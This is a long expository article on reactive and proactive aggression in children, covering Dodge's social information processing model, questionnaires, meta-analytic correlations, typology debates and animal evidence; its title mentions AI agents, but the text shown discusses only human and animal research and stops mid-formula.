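# Reactive and Proactive Aggression: Their Cognitive Causes, and Which Pattern Conflict Between AI Agents Would Resemble

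## Two kinds of aggression and the beliefs thought to drive them

Psychologists define aggression as behaviour that aims to harm someone, and they often classify it by its purpose. Suppose a boy at nursery knocks down a tower that a girl has built from blocks. If he does it in revenge, because she laughed and he thought she was laughing at him, psychologists call it reactive aggression. If he does it to get the blocks, because he has learned that anyone can take them once a tower is down, they call it proactive aggression, even though the push looks the same.

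The two explanations also give the boy different beliefs. If he is taking revenge, he believes the girl meant to insult him, and he may well be wrong. If he is after the blocks, he only needs to believe that pushing will get him what he wants. Since the 1980s, researchers studying children, especially the American psychologist Kenneth Dodge and his colleagues, have proposed that this difference holds generally. In their view, reading hostile intent into what others do leads to reactive aggression, and expecting aggression to bring rewards leads to proactive aggression.

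### What the terms cover

Matthys and Schutter (2025), in *The Role of Goals, Outcome Expectations, and Normative Beliefs*, define aggression as any behaviour aimed at harming or injuring another person. Kempes, Matthys and colleagues (2005), in *Reactive and proactive aggression in children*, use a slightly wider definition that includes harm to objects, such as the tower. They point out that the harm need not be physical, so humiliating someone and spreading malicious gossip also count. Aggression is narrower than antisocial behaviour, which also includes non-aggressive acts such as lying, truancy and stealing, as when a boy takes the blocks while the builder is out of the room.

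Reactive aggression is a response to a perceived threat, provocation or frustration, usually with anger. The perception can be mistaken, as when someone lashes out at laughter that was about something else. Proactive aggression, which many authors call instrumental aggression, is planned and used to obtain something, such as goods, status or control over others. Connor, Newcorn and colleagues (2019) add in *Maladaptive Aggression*, a psychiatric review, that reactive aggression comes with strong emotion and high bodily arousal, while proactive aggression comes with little of either.

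Connor and colleagues also write that harm is not the goal of instrumental aggression, which seems to conflict with defining aggression as behaviour that aims at harm. The two statements are consistent if harm can be a means to another goal. The boy who wants the blocks intends to wreck the tower, but he would have no reason to do so if the blocks were lying loose, whereas the boy who wants revenge has wrecking the tower as his goal.

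Kempes and colleagues note that most legal systems made a similar distinction centuries before psychologists did, separating voluntary manslaughter, a killing in the heat of passion after strong provocation, from first-degree murder. Biologists draw a similar line in animals between defensive and predatory attack, but Kempes and colleagues urge caution about this comparison. A predator does not threaten or provoke its prey, and it attacks members of other species, so what looks like cold aggression may just be feeding.

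A single act can mix the two kinds of aggression. Connor and colleagues give the example of the 1999 murders at Columbine High School, which were cold and planned but also motivated by anger. Some researchers doubt that the two kinds are distinct enough for the distinction to be useful.

### Frustration and reward

The distinction between reactive and proactive aggression came from two competing theories, each originally meant to explain aggression in general. In 1939 John Dollard and his colleagues argued that aggression results from frustration, when something blocks a person from reaching a goal. Leonard Berkowitz later refined this theory and gave anger a central role. Albert Bandura argued instead that people learn aggression by watching others and by finding out that it works, and that they use it when they expect it to work.

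Both theories can start from the fact that the girl has blocks the boy wants. A follower of Dollard would call this a blocked goal and say that the boy's anger about it led to the push. A follower of Bandura would call it an opportunity and ask what happened the last time the boy pushed something over.

Until the 1960s, researchers treated aggression as more or less one kind of behaviour, so their theories seemed to conflict. According to Kempes and colleagues, Berkowitz and Bandura gradually came to accept that each had described a different aspect of it. Dodge (2024), in *Children's Defensive Mindset*, a review of his life's research, also concludes that both men were right, in different contexts. In 1987, Dodge and John Coie created a questionnaire for teachers that scores the two kinds separately. For instance, how often a child strikes back when teased counts towards the reactive score,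 and how often he threatens others to get his own way counts towards the proactive score.

Expected reward was part of Bandura's theory from the start, but the role of judged intent in the frustration theory was less settled. Berkowitz (1989), in *Frustration-aggression hypothesis*, argued that a frustration produces an inclination to aggress to the degree that it arouses unpleasant feeling, even when nobody aimed it at the person. How the person interprets the frustration can change how unpleasant it is. On this view, the thought "she did it on purpose" can make the boy angrier, but he could have been angry without it. Dodge gives the thought a larger role. He calls a bias towards hostile interpretations a "fundamental (almost necessary)" process in reactive aggression, and the research on children set out to test his version.

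### A belief about intent and a belief about payoff

Hostile attribution is judging that another agent meant harm when the evidence about its intent is ambiguous. To study it, researchers need ambiguous provocations, which are harms that could be either accidental or intentional. In one of Dodge's early experiments, a boy was competing for a prize by working on a puzzle. During a break, he heard over an intercom what he took to be his rival entering the room where his half-finished puzzle lay. The rival remarked that the boy had got a lot done, and then there was a crash. It was unclear from the recording whether the rival had caused it by accident or on purpose. In another version, the rival announced that he was going to mess the puzzle up, so a boy who concluded that the rival meant harm was correct and was not showing hostile attribution.

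Most studies are less elaborate and use vignettes, which are short situations described to the child or shown on film. For example, the child imagines that a classmate spills milk on their lap or touches them on the shoulder from behind. Researchers then ask why the classmate did it and what the child would do next.

Dodge draws two hypotheses from this. The first is that the same child will retaliate when he thinks the spill was deliberate but not when he thinks it was an accident. The second is about differences between children, and predicts that a child who regularly sees hostility in ambiguous acts will develop lasting problems with aggression. The first could be true even if the second is false. Every child might retaliate only when he thinks he has been insulted, while the most aggressive children differ from the rest in some other way, such as getting angrier when they feel insulted.

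The belief about payoff has two components, which Matthys and Schutter stress should be kept separate. An outcome expectancy is a belief about how likely an action is to bring a given result. An outcome value is how much the person cares about that result. Two children may agree that pushing over the tower will probably make the girl cry, even if only one of them cares.

A model that Fontaine and Dodge (2006) set out in *Real-Time Decision Making and Aggressive Behavior in Youth* combines the two by multiplication. In the notation that Dodge gives for it, the acceptability score for an outcome *i* is

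OS*ᵢ* = OE*ᵢ* × OV*ᵢ*

where OE*ᵢ* is the expectancy of the outcome and OV*ᵢ* its value. The score for the whole action is the sum over all the outcomes that the child considers. These may be practical (will I get the blocks?), social (will they like me?), internal (will I feel good?) or moral (is this right?).

In an invented example, the boy thinks pushing is 80% likely to get him the blocks, which he values at +5, and 50% likely to get him a scolding from the teacher, which he values at −6. The expected value of pushing is 4 − 3 = +1. A second boy has the same expectancies but minds a scolding twice as much, at −12, so for him the expected value is 4 − 6 = −2. A questionnaire that measured only how likely the boys thought each outcome was would show no difference between them.

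In this model, a child acts on a response when it meets some minimum of acceptability, which an angry mood or tiredness can lower. The sum describes what children's choices depend on, and Dodge does not claim that they literally do it.

### Where each belief enters

In 1994, Nicki Crick and Dodge had already put both beliefs into a single framework, the social information processing model. It describes what happens in a child's mind between an event and the child's response. *A Dual-Mode Social-Information-Processing Model to Explain Individual Differences in Children's Aggressive Behavior* (Verhoef, van Dijk and de Castro, 2021) lists its six steps: the child takes in cues, interprets them, sets a goal, thinks of possible responses, evaluates them and carries one out.

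In the first step, the boy who takes revenge hears a laugh and sees the girl glance his way. In the second, he concludes that she is mocking him, which is a hostile attribution. He gets angry, and getting even becomes his goal.

The boy who wants the blocks may correctly see that the girl is busy and means him no harm. His path to aggression begins at the third step, when he sets a goal and having the blocks matters more to him than staying on good terms with her. At the fifth step, he compares asking, offering a swap, waiting and pushing, and rates pushing best. His rating depends on what he expects each response to lead to (outcome expectancy) and how much he values that result (outcome value). Kempes and colleagues link reactive aggression to trouble taking in and interpreting cues, and proactive aggression to the later steps of choosing goals and responses.

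That division is neater than the model itself. A child who goes through all six steps evaluates his response whatever provoked him, so the boy who wants revenge must also judge that pushing is worth it. Dodge writes that a hostile attribution leads to aggression only if the child also judges that aggression will have a good result, such as stopping the provocation or relieving a bad feeling. His example is the depressed child, who is as ready as the aggressive child to see hostility but withdraws because he thinks hitting back would be a bad move.

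Children may also skip steps. Fontaine and Dodge allow for impulsive responses that bypass evaluation. Verhoef and colleagues go further and propose that a very agitated child can pass straight from a cue to a habitual reaction, such as "if frustrated, then fight", without judging the other person's intent. Such a child would be reactively aggressive without making a hostile attribution, which is consistent with Berkowitz's theory but hard to explain with a theory that treats the judgement of intent as almost necessary.

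### Four predictions

Crick and Dodge (1996), in *Social information-processing mechanisms in reactive and proactive aggression*, stated the claim about children aged 9 to 12 in a strong form, with the word "only". Only reactively aggressive children would show a hostile bias in judging their peers' intentions, because that bias leads to reactive anger. And only proactively aggressive children would take a relatively favourable view of aggression and its consequences, because expected gains are what motivate proactive aggression. (A further hypothesis concerned goals: proactively aggressive children would choose getting things over getting along more often than nonaggressive children would.)

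The word "only" makes the claim easier to refute, because each belief must relate to one kind of aggression and not to the other. But many children show both kinds, so even if hostile attribution leads only to reactive aggression, it will still correlate somewhat with proactive aggression. The fair test therefore uses the unique association, which is the relation between a belief and one kind of aggression after researchers statistically remove that kind's overlap with the other. Stated as unique associations, the claim amounts to four predictions.

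1. **Hostile attribution relates to reactive aggression.** It would count against this if children with high reactive scores saw hostility in the spilt milk no more often than other children did. So would finding that children retaliate just as readily on the occasions when they believe the spill was an accident.
2. **Hostile attribution does not relate to proactive aggression.** The damaging result here is a unique association with proactive aggression, above all one about as large as the association with reactive aggression. Hostile attribution would then look like a feature of aggressive children in general.
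3. **Positive outcome expectancy relates to proactive aggression.** This fails if children who bully and threaten to get their way expect no more from aggression than their classmates do. The theory would have some room to reply that they value the gains more, or mind the costs less, but the reply needs evidence about values.
4. **Positive outcome expectancy does not relate to reactive aggression.** A unique association between expecting aggression to work and hitting back in anger would count against it.

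Predictions 2 and 4 are that a relation is absent, and a small study can easily miss a relation that exists. If hostile attribution correlates significantly with reactive aggression but not with proactive aggression, that is weak evidence that the two correlations differ, because they may be close together on either side of the significance threshold. Better evidence would be a large sample in which the correlation with proactive aggression is close to zero, or a direct comparison of the two correlations.

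Predictions 1 and 3 could both come true without either belief causing aggression. In the case of hostile attribution, Dodge notes that a child may become aggressive first, provoke his classmates into treating him badly, and then reasonably learn to expect hostility from them. Ruling that out requires experiments or studies that follow the same children over time.

Prediction 4 is the most at risk of failing, because in the model that produced it, the angry child already judges whether retaliation will do any good. Whether the prediction holds depends largely on which outcomes children are asked about. In one early study, which Matthys and Schutter describe, children rated how confident they were that aggression would bring each of six results: tangible rewards, approval from adults, approval from peers, an end to bad treatment, the victim's suffering, and a feeling of satisfaction with themselves.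 A boy who hits back at a child who teases him may expect no toys from it and still be quite sure that the teasing will stop. Prediction 4 could well hold for him if he is asked about toys, but Dodge's own account gives reason to expect it to fail if he is asked about the teasing.

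## Whether the two kinds can be told apart

Testing each of the four predictions requires separate scores for reactive and proactive aggression. If the two scores mostly measure the same thing, even a very good measure of a child's beliefs cannot show which kind of aggression those beliefs go with. Critics say the scores do overlap this much, and some also say that reactive and proactive aggression are not separate kinds in people at all.

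### How researchers score the two kinds

The most widely used measure is a short questionnaire that Dodge and Coie wrote for teachers. The Child Development Project's *PRO/REAC Questionnaire* (2023), from a long-running American study of children, adapts it for parents, who rate six statements from "never true" to "always true". Three statements make up the reactive score and cover striking back when teased, blaming other children for fights, and overreacting when accidentally hurt by a peer, on the assumption that the peer meant it. The other three make up the proactive score and cover using threats and bullying to get one's own way, getting other children to gang up on someone, and using force to dominate.

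The statement about accidents is a problem for the theory because it describes hostile attribution. A child who regularly reads malice into accidents gets a higher reactive score for that reason alone, so some of the correlation between hostile attribution and reactive aggression is built into the measure. The wording varies, and *Do My Reactions Outweigh My Actions?*, a study of preschoolers, uses "Overreacts angrily to accidents", which leaves out what the child assumes.

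For older children and adults, many researchers use the Reactive-Proactive Aggression Questionnaire, which people usually fill in about themselves. *The Reactive–Proactive Aggression Questionnaire* (Raine, Dodge and colleagues, 2006) introduced it with 334 boys aged 16. It has 11 reactive and 12 proactive items, and respondents rate how often each occurs on a three-point scale. Getting angry when provoked is a reactive item, and hurting others to win a game is a proactive one. The reactive items in a parents' version, CUHK's *(418) Reactive and Proactive Aggression Questionnaire*, include having temper tantrums and becoming angry after losing a game. Neither involves harming anyone, so a hot-tempered child who never hits anyone can still get a fairly high reactive score.

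Raine and colleagues used factor analysis to test whether the answers form one score or two, and a two-factor model fitted well in both halves of their sample. Cima, Raine and colleagues, in *Validation of the Dutch Reactive Proactive Questionnaire (RPQ)*, found the same structure among 845 people, some of them criminal offenders. This is weaker support than it may seem, because two factors can fit better than one even when people who score high on one nearly always score high on the other.

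Questionnaires also depend on the respondent knowing why the child was aggressive. Little, Brauner and colleagues (2003), in *Rethinking Aggression*, prefer to ask young people about their own motives because other people find intent hard to judge. But aggressive boys tend to underestimate how aggressive they are, and people can be wrong about their own reasons.

Observers can classify aggression without asking anyone, by watching children in a classroom or at free play and noting what came before each aggressive act, what it looked like and what followed. They code the act as reactive if a boy goes red and hits the child who has just knocked down his tower, and as proactive if he calmly pushes a girl and leaves with her blocks. A few researchers have instead used a laboratory game in which a child plays pinball against an unseen opponent. The child can press one button to tilt the opponent's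 machine, which helps the child win and counts as proactive, or another to blast the opponent with noise, which brings no advantage and counts as reactive. The rules allow both, so it is unclear whether the child means harm by either.

Psychologists who study violent offenders often work from police reports, court records and prison files. Dewey Cornell and colleagues, in *Psychopathy in Instrumental and Reactive Violent Offenders* (1996), had coders rate each offence on features such as planning, provocation, anger and whether the offender was pursuing a goal such as money. Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter, in *In Cold Blood* (2002), rated killings by 125 Canadian prisoners on a four-point scale from purely reactive to purely instrumental, with two mixed categories between. They judged over 90% of the killings by psychopathic offenders to be mainly or purely instrumental, compared with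 about half of those by other offenders. An advantage of this method is that coders rate a single act, often with a lot of information about it. But much of their information about motive comes from the offender, who may have good reason to claim that the victim provoked the attack.

### Why the scores correlate, and how strongly

Across 51 samples totaling 17,965 children and adolescents, reactive and proactive aggression have an average correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation ranges from −0.10 in one sample to 0.89 in another, and differences in how aggression was measured account for most of the variation that can be explained. *Proactive and reactive aggression in childhood and adolescence* (Card and Little, 2006), a meta-analysis of how each kind relates to children's adjustment, also found a strong correlation.

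| Method | Samples | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 40 | 0.70 |
| Pinball game with tilt and noise | 4 | 0.45 |
| Observation of behaviour | 7 | 0.20 |

The most informative comparison comes from a 1989 study by Joseph Price and Dodge, who measured reactive and proactive aggression in the same children using two methods. The correlation between the two kinds was 0.83 in teachers' questionnaires but 0.05 when observers coded individual acts.

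One reason for the gap is that a teacher who thinks a boy is aggressive may rate him high on every item about aggression, without judging each one separately. Explaining the distinction to teachers beforehand does not seem to prevent this, since a study that did so still found a correlation of 0.82.

Another reason is that questionnaires rate children while observers rate acts. Suppose the boy from the nursery pushes over one tower in revenge and later pushes over another to get the blocks. An observer can easily tell the two pushes apart, but the teacher rates the boy's behaviour overall, so the boy gets high scores for both kinds. A high correlation between children's scores therefore shows that the same children tend to commit both kinds of aggression, not that the two kinds are alike.

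The correlation between reactive and proactive aggression also varies with how researchers define proactive aggression. The correlation averaged 0.36 when they defined it as taking objects or gaining some other practical advantage, and 0.74 when they defined it as bullying. Every study in the bullying group used questionnaires, though, so the method probably explains some of the difference.

The low correlation from observation also calls for caution, because the seven samples came from only three studies and none of the children was older than nine. Observers watch each child for a limited time and aggression is fairly rare, so chance strongly affects their counts, which pushes any correlation towards zero. They may also miss planned aggression entirely if the child waits until no adult is looking. The true correlation between the two kinds is probably higher than 0.20 but lower than the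 questionnaire figure. The questionnaire figure still matters more for most research on children's beliefs, because most of that research used questionnaires. The overlap between the two kinds in questionnaire scores also distorts the findings on hostile attribution.

### Separating why from how

Little and colleagues blamed much of the overlap on items whose wording mixes the form of an act (how someone is aggressive) with its function (why). "Strikes back when teased" and "uses force to dominate" both describe physical aggression, so a boy who often hits people may score high on both, whatever his reasons.

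They tried to separate the two with questionnaires from 1,723 pupils in Berlin, whose average age was 14. Some items described only a form of aggression, such as "I'm the kind of person who often fights with others". Others gave a reason for the same behaviour, such as fighting back when hurt or starting fights to get something. A parallel set covered relational aggression, which damages someone's friendships or standing, for instance by telling friends to stop liking them.

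The next step was statistical. For each pupil, they predicted the score on the items with a reason from the score on the items without one, and kept only the difference:

residual = *R* − (*a* + *bF*)

Here *R* is the pupil's score for, say, fighting in retaliation, *F* is their score for fighting in general, and *a* and *b* are the numbers that give the best prediction across the whole sample. Averaging the residuals for physical and relational aggression gave each pupil one reactive score and one instrumental score.

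In an invented example, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.8. Anna scores 3 for fighting, so the formula predicts a retaliation score of 2.9. Her actual score is 3.4, which leaves a residual of +0.5. Ben scores 1.5 for fighting, so his predicted retaliation score is 1.7. His actual score is 2.2, so his residual is also +0.5. Anna fights far more than Ben, but both retaliate more than their fighting scores predict, and by the same amount.

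Scored this way, reactive and instrumental aggression were uncorrelated, after decades of correlations of 0.6 and 0.7. But the residuals measure something narrower than the original scores did. They leave out how aggressive a pupil is and keep only the balance of reasons for the aggression. If many of the pupils who fight a lot are both hot-tempered and calculating, the procedure removes that overlap.

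The same arithmetic may explain an odd finding in the study. Little and colleagues expected pupils with low scores for both reasons to be meek and reserved, but these pupils were highly aggressive. A pupil who never fights has a predicted retaliation score close to the bottom of the scale, so their actual score cannot fall far below it. Only pupils who fight a good deal can score well below the prediction, by reporting many fights and few reasons for them. The group with the lowest scores for both reasons may therefore have been largely made up of aggressive pupils who did not recognise their motives in the list.

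Other attempts to separate form from function have not always shown the two kinds to be independent. In the three studies of this type among the 51 samples, the correlations between reactive and proactive aggression were −0.10, 0.18 and 0.85. A later teacher questionnaire, the Instrument for Reactive and Proactive Aggression, measures why a child is aggressive separately from how often, and gives correlations close to zero. But its proactive items cover domination and intimidation and leave out taking things, which was the original example of instrumental aggression.

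### Looking for purely proactive children

If the two kinds of aggression had different causes, one might expect some children to be only reactively aggressive and others to be only proactively aggressive. Children who are only reactively aggressive are easy to find, but most children with high proactive scores also have high reactive scores.

Little and colleagues did report a group high on instrumental reasons only, containing 368 of their 1,723 pupils. The group was everyone in the top third for instrumental reasons but not for reactive ones. If the two scores are unrelated, that rule will select about two pupils in nine, here about 383, so the group's size shows only that the scores were unrelated. Its members did about as well at school as typical pupils and were no worse at controlling frustration. Their best friends saw them as more aggressive than typical pupils, while their teachers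 saw little relational aggression in them. If teachers often don't see planned aggression, their ratings, on which much of this research depends, will miss some of it.

More recent studies derive the groups from the data. Latent profile analysis groups people with similar combinations of scores, and researchers compare how well different numbers of groups fit. Lohbeck (2022), in *Reactive and Proactive Aggression among Children and Adolescents*, applied it to 1,468 German pupils aged 9 to 18. She found three groups, which differed in how much of both kinds of aggression they reported, and no proactive-only group.

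Lohbeck also reviews earlier studies with similar results. Smeets, Oostermeijer and colleagues (2016), in *Are Proactive and Reactive Aggression Meaningful Distinctions in Adolescents?*, for example, found four groups among 587 adolescents, and reactive aggression was higher than proactive aggression in all four. Maneiro, Argudo and Gómez-Fraguela (2022), in *Distinctiveness of Reactive and Proactive Aggression from a Variable- and Person-based Approach*, compared 231 juvenile offenders with 321 young people from the community. They found a low group, a moderately reactive group and a mixed group, and the mixed group had the most severe problems in both samples. One reading of these results is that proactive aggression shows how serious a child's aggression has become, and that children add it to reactive aggression after discovering that aggression works.

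The main evidence against that reading comes from *Do Distinct Groups of Reactively and Proactively Aggressive Children Exist?* by van Dijk, Hubbard and colleagues (2021). They suspected that earlier studies had missed the proactive children because their questionnaires did not separate reactive from proactive motives, so they used the Instrument for Reactive and Proactive Aggression. They called a child predominantly proactive if the child's proactive motives were at least one and a half times as strong as the reactive ones. In a school sample, 24% of the aggressive children met this standard, as did 10% and 16% in two clinical samples.

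These children were predominantly but not purely proactive. A model in which each child in the reactive and proactive groups had only one motive fitted worse. The evidence was less clear in the clinical samples, where a model without a proactive group fitted better on one of the three measures of fit. The groups differed as expected on only 7 of 34 other measures. All seven were reports by teachers or classmates, and teachers had also supplied the ratings of motive. None of the 17 measures from parents or the children themselves separated the groups. So some children's aggression does seem to be mostly about getting their way, but it is still unclear whether they are a distinct type or just children whom teachers see as bullies.

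### The case for abandoning the distinction

Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson (2001) questioned whether even a single act can be assigned to one kind, which is a more basic problem than whether the same children show both. They argued that the dichotomy had been useful early on and still captured something important about other animals, but that psychologists should "pull the plug" on it for human aggression.

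They had two objections. The first is that the traditional definitions mix up a person's purpose with whether the person acts automatically or after deliberation. Under those definitions, hostile aggression has to be impulsive as well as aimed at harm, and instrumental aggression has to be premeditated as well as aimed at some other goal. The second is that people often have several motives for a single act.

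Planned revenge and impulsive theft show how serious the first objection is. Suppose a classmate humiliates a boy on Monday, and the boy waits until Friday to beat the classmate up at a bus stop where no teacher can see. Now suppose a teenager walking past a café grabs a phone from a table on impulse and shoves the owner when she holds on.

| Act | Provoked and angry | Planned | Main goal |
|---|---|---|---|
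| Hitting back at once | Yes | No | Harm |
| Revenge after four days | Yes | Yes | Harm |
| Planned robbery | No | Yes | Gain |
| Snatching a phone on impulse | No | No | Gain |

The traditional definitions fit the first and third acts perfectly. The other two fit neither definition, because they don't combine planning and purpose in the way the definitions assume. Plenty of violence is like this, committed over a grudge or because an opportunity suddenly arose.

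One solution is to classify acts by purpose alone and treat planning as a separate question. Revenge is then reactive even if the boy waits a long time, and stealing the phone is proactive even if the teenager acts quickly. The theory about beliefs would need little change because it never depended on planning. The boy acts on what he thinks his classmate meant, and the teenager on what he expects a shove to get him. But this solution requires giving up the usual definition of proactive aggression as planned, along with questionnaire items that use anger or a quick temper as a substitute for motive.

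Cases with mixed motives are harder to classify. The boy at the bus stop may want his classmate to suffer and also want to deter everyone else from humiliating him. Anderson and Bushman (2002) note in *Human Aggression* that even hostile aggression may have a rational goal, such as discouraging future provocations. If the boy would have stayed at home had either motive been missing, there is no fact about which one was the real purpose.

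Bushman and Anderson's own solution in that review is to distinguish immediate goals from ultimate ones. A robber and an attacker both have harm as an immediate goal, but the robber's ultimate goal is usually profit, just as the boy in the nursery may wreck the tower to get the blocks. This solution keeps much of the distinction they had proposed to abandon a year earlier, but drops the requirement that each act have only one ultimate goal.

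Reid Fontaine, who worked with Dodge on the model of expected outcomes, defended the distinction in *Disentangling the Psychology and Law of Instrumental and Reactive Subtypes of Aggression* (2007). Bushman and Anderson had also argued against it by pointing out that courts have trouble separating murder from killings in the heat of passion. Fontaine replied that the legal and psychological distinctions are less alike than people assume, because psychologists want to explain why someone attacked, whereas a court has to decide how much to blame him.

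The legal and psychological distinctions can therefore classify the same killing differently. Under the traditional rule, provocation can reduce murder to manslaughter only if it was enough to make a reasonable person lose control and the killer had no time to cool off. A man who kills over a harmless remark that he took as a deadly insult may be guilty of murder even though his aggression was clearly reactive. The same may be true of the man who broods for four days. Courts struggle with such cases because they have to assign blame, so their difficulties are little evidence about whether the psychological kinds are real. Fontaine's reply answers the legal part of the objection, but it doesn't settle how to classify the aggression of the boy at the bus stop, who had two motives.

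For him, the better answer is that function is a matter of degree. A researcher can rate how far an act was a response to provocation, and separately how far it was a way of getting something. Two ratings are better than a single scale from reactive to instrumental, like the one Woodworth and Porter used for killings, because a single scale puts an act strong in both motives in the middle, next to an act with hardly any motive at all. Separate ratings also let researchers study the beliefs that go with each motive in the same person and even in the same act, which they need to do to test the claim that each belief goes with only one kind of aggression.

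### Attack in other animals, and an argument from evolution

Bushman and Anderson made an exception for other animals, where the evidence is clearer. In the early 1960s, John Flynn and his colleagues at Yale University sent small electric currents into the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, of cats. Stimulation near the middle of the hypothalamus produced a defensive attack, in which the cat arched its back, raised its hair, hissed and struck out with its claws. When they stimulated points further to the side, the cat showed almost none of this excitement, but quietly stalked a rat and bit it in the neck. The two kinds of attack therefore look different and depend on partly different places in the brain.

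The finding about defensive attack applies to people fairly well, since mammals share much of the system involved in responding to threats, though researchers cannot repeat the experiment on healthy people. It doesn't particularly support hostile attribution, because the current made the cat attack when no one was threatening it, and presumably without any judgement of anyone's intent. If human reactive aggression depends on the same system, a judgement of intent may be one of several triggers, as Berkowitz thought.

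The cat's quiet attack is a poor model for proactive aggression, because the two have little in common besides calmness. Kempes and colleagues warn that a hunting animal may simply be feeding, and specialists in animal behaviour have had similar doubts about using rats that kill mice to study aggression. Most fighting between members of the same species, over territory or rank, also looks nothing like stalking prey. A child who threatens a classmate to get the better seat has learned that threats work, whereas the cat doesn't have to learn that biting works before it attacks.

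The primatologist Richard Wrangham uses a better comparison in *Two Types of Aggression in Human Evolution* (2018), because it involves animals attacking their own kind. Groups of male chimpanzees sometimes move quietly into a neighbouring community's range and, if they find a lone victim, kill him at little risk to themselves. Wrangham counts these raids as proactive aggression, along with human ambushes, executions and much of war. Chimpanzees also often have outbursts of reactive aggression within their own communities. People have far fewer, and in that respect are more like bonobos. In his view, humans are highly prone to proactive aggression but not very prone to reactive aggression.

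Wrangham explains the combination by a long history of executions. Once our ancestors could plan together, they could kill men who kept attacking others in their own group. If the victims were mostly hot-tempered, generations of such killings would have selected against reactive aggression. The executioners were aggressive too, but Wrangham points out that their aggression was proactive, so selection could reduce reactive aggression while sparing or even favouring the proactive kind.

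The argument requires the two kinds to have partly separate inherited causes, and twin studies modestly support this. The genetic influences on reactive and proactive aggression overlap, but only partly when boys report on their own behavior. The claim about executions is much harder to check. Small societies have executed violent men in recent times, but nobody can observe how often this happened over hundreds of thousands of years, or how often the men were executed for hot temper rather than calculated bullying.

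Even if Wrangham is right about the past, his argument concerns how readily a species engages in each kind of aggression, so it does not show what individuals believe when they fight. His scheme also depends on the link between planning and purpose that Bushman and Anderson disputed. People in many societies have gone on raids to avenge the killing of a relative. Such a raid is as carefully planned as any ambush, but the raiders are angry and would not have gone if they had thought the death was an accident.

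## Studies that measured hostile attribution and expected payoff together

A test requires separate scores for the two kinds of aggression and measures of both hostile attribution and expected payoff in the same people. A study of hostile attribution alone can provide evidence only on the first two predictions, and the earliest research had this limitation.

### The first studies of hostile attribution

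In 1987 Dodge and Coie published four studies as *Social Information-Processing Factors in Reactive and Proactive Aggression in Children's Peer Groups*. In the first, with 259 primary-school children, they developed their teacher questionnaire. In the second, with 339 children, they collected classmates' opinions. Classmates tended to reject both kinds of aggressive children, but they saw only the proactively aggressive boys as leaders and as having a sense of humour.

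The third study tested the theory on 117 boys in five groups. Four were groups of boys whom their classmates rejected: one reactively aggressive, one proactively aggressive, one both and one neither. The fifth was a group of average boys. All the boys watched filmed vignettes of provocations and judged the provoker's intent. Only the two reactively aggressive groups showed a hostile bias and had trouble reading the cues to intent.

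This design is useful because it includes boys who were only proactively aggressive. If hostile attribution were typical of aggressive boys in general, or of unpopular ones, these boys should have shown it too. But if the five groups were about equal in size, each had only about 23 boys. With groups that small, a real difference of half a standard deviation would reach statistical significance less than half the time, so the proactive boys could have had a weaker bias that the study missed.

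The fourth study measured how often each of 127 children showed reactive and proactive aggression in free play. Children who made more hostile attributions were more often reactively aggressive, but not more often proactively aggressive. This is better evidence than a correlation with teachers' ratings, because the reactive scale teachers use includes an item about assuming that a peer hurt them on purpose, which overlaps with hostile attribution. The two correlations may still have been similar, since in a sample of 127 a correlation of 0.20 would be statistically significant but one of 0.15 would not.

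### Both beliefs in the same children

In *Social information-processing mechanisms in reactive and proactive aggression* (1996), Crick and Dodge measured both hostile attribution and expected payoff. They identified reactively aggressive, proactively aggressive and nonaggressive groups among 624 children and presented them with vignettes. They concluded that all three of their hypotheses were "at least partially supported".

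The result on payoffs seems to have been clearer. Matthys and Schutter report that only the proactively aggressive children rated verbal and physical aggression relatively favourably. They also cared less than the others about staying on good terms with a classmate and more about things like getting a toy.

Some later authors cite the whole study as a plain confirmation, but "partially" matters when a hypothesis contains "only". For example, reactively aggressive children might see more hostility than nonaggressive children without clearly differing from proactively aggressive ones, which would support prediction 1 but leave prediction 2 undecided.

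A year later, Dodge, Lochman and colleagues (1997), in *Reactive and proactive aggression in school children*, divided 585 boys and girls into four groups: reactive, proactive, both and neither. Only the two groups with proactive aggression expected aggression to bring good results. As predictions 3 and 4 require, the children who were only reactively aggressive did not.

The findings about the reactive groups fit the theory less exactly. These children had histories of physical abuse, early behaviour problems and difficulties with their peers, and they were poor at taking in social cues and solving social problems. Dodge and colleagues do not list hostile attribution among the differences in their summary. The problems are related, since a boy who misses an apology may well misjudge the bump that came before it, but missing a cue differs from reading malice into it. The study supports the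 claim about expected payoffs more directly than the claim about hostile attribution.

The same researchers then classified 50 chronically violent boys with psychiatric problems as reactively or proactively violent and compared the two groups. The groups differed in the age at which their problems began, how well adjusted they were and how they processed social information. The distinction therefore seems meaningful even among very violent boys, although a sample of 50 split into two groups can reliably reveal only fairly large differences.

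Another study from the 1990s used observation instead of ratings. The researchers formed eleven play groups, each with six African-American boys aged 8 who already knew one another. Each group met for 45 minutes on five consecutive days, and trained observers coded films of the sessions. After the second and fourth sessions, interviewers asked the boys about their judgements of intent and their expectations.

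The results closely matched the theory. Boys who were often proactively aggressive expected good outcomes from aggression and assertion, while those who were often reactively aggressive tended to make hostile attributions. A teacher's general opinion of a boy could not have produced this pattern, so the study is more persuasive than its size would suggest.

The study was small, though, and observers watched each of the 66 boys for less than four hours. The boys influenced one another, so they were not independent cases. One bully can victimize five playmates, and a different mix of boys might have behaved differently. The expectation measure also combined aggression with assertion, and a confident boy may expect to do well by speaking up for himself without expecting aggression to work.

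### Which rewards aggressive children expect

The questionnaire about six possible results of aggression, from tangible rewards to satisfaction with oneself, comes from a 1986 study by Perry, Perry and Rasmussen. Matthys and Schutter report that aggressive children in grades four to seven were more confident than their classmates that aggression would bring tangible rewards and stop others from treating them badly.

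Only the first of these expectations is about gain in the usual sense. A child who hits back to stop the teasing could also hold the second. Perry and his colleagues did not separate reactive from proactive aggression, so their results cannot show which expectation went with which kind.

Smithmyer and colleagues did separate reactive from proactive aggression, in a study of imprisoned boys aged 13 to 18. Boys with higher proactive scores expected better results from aggression, even after the researchers removed the overlap with reactive aggression. They found no such relation for reactive aggression. The study directly tested predictions 3 and 4, and the results matched both.

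The method can exaggerate how cleanly the two kinds differ, however. In a standard regression, the unique association of a belief with proactive aggression is

*b*ₚ = (*r*ₚ − *r*ᵣ × *r*ₚᵣ) / (1 − *r*ₚᵣ²)

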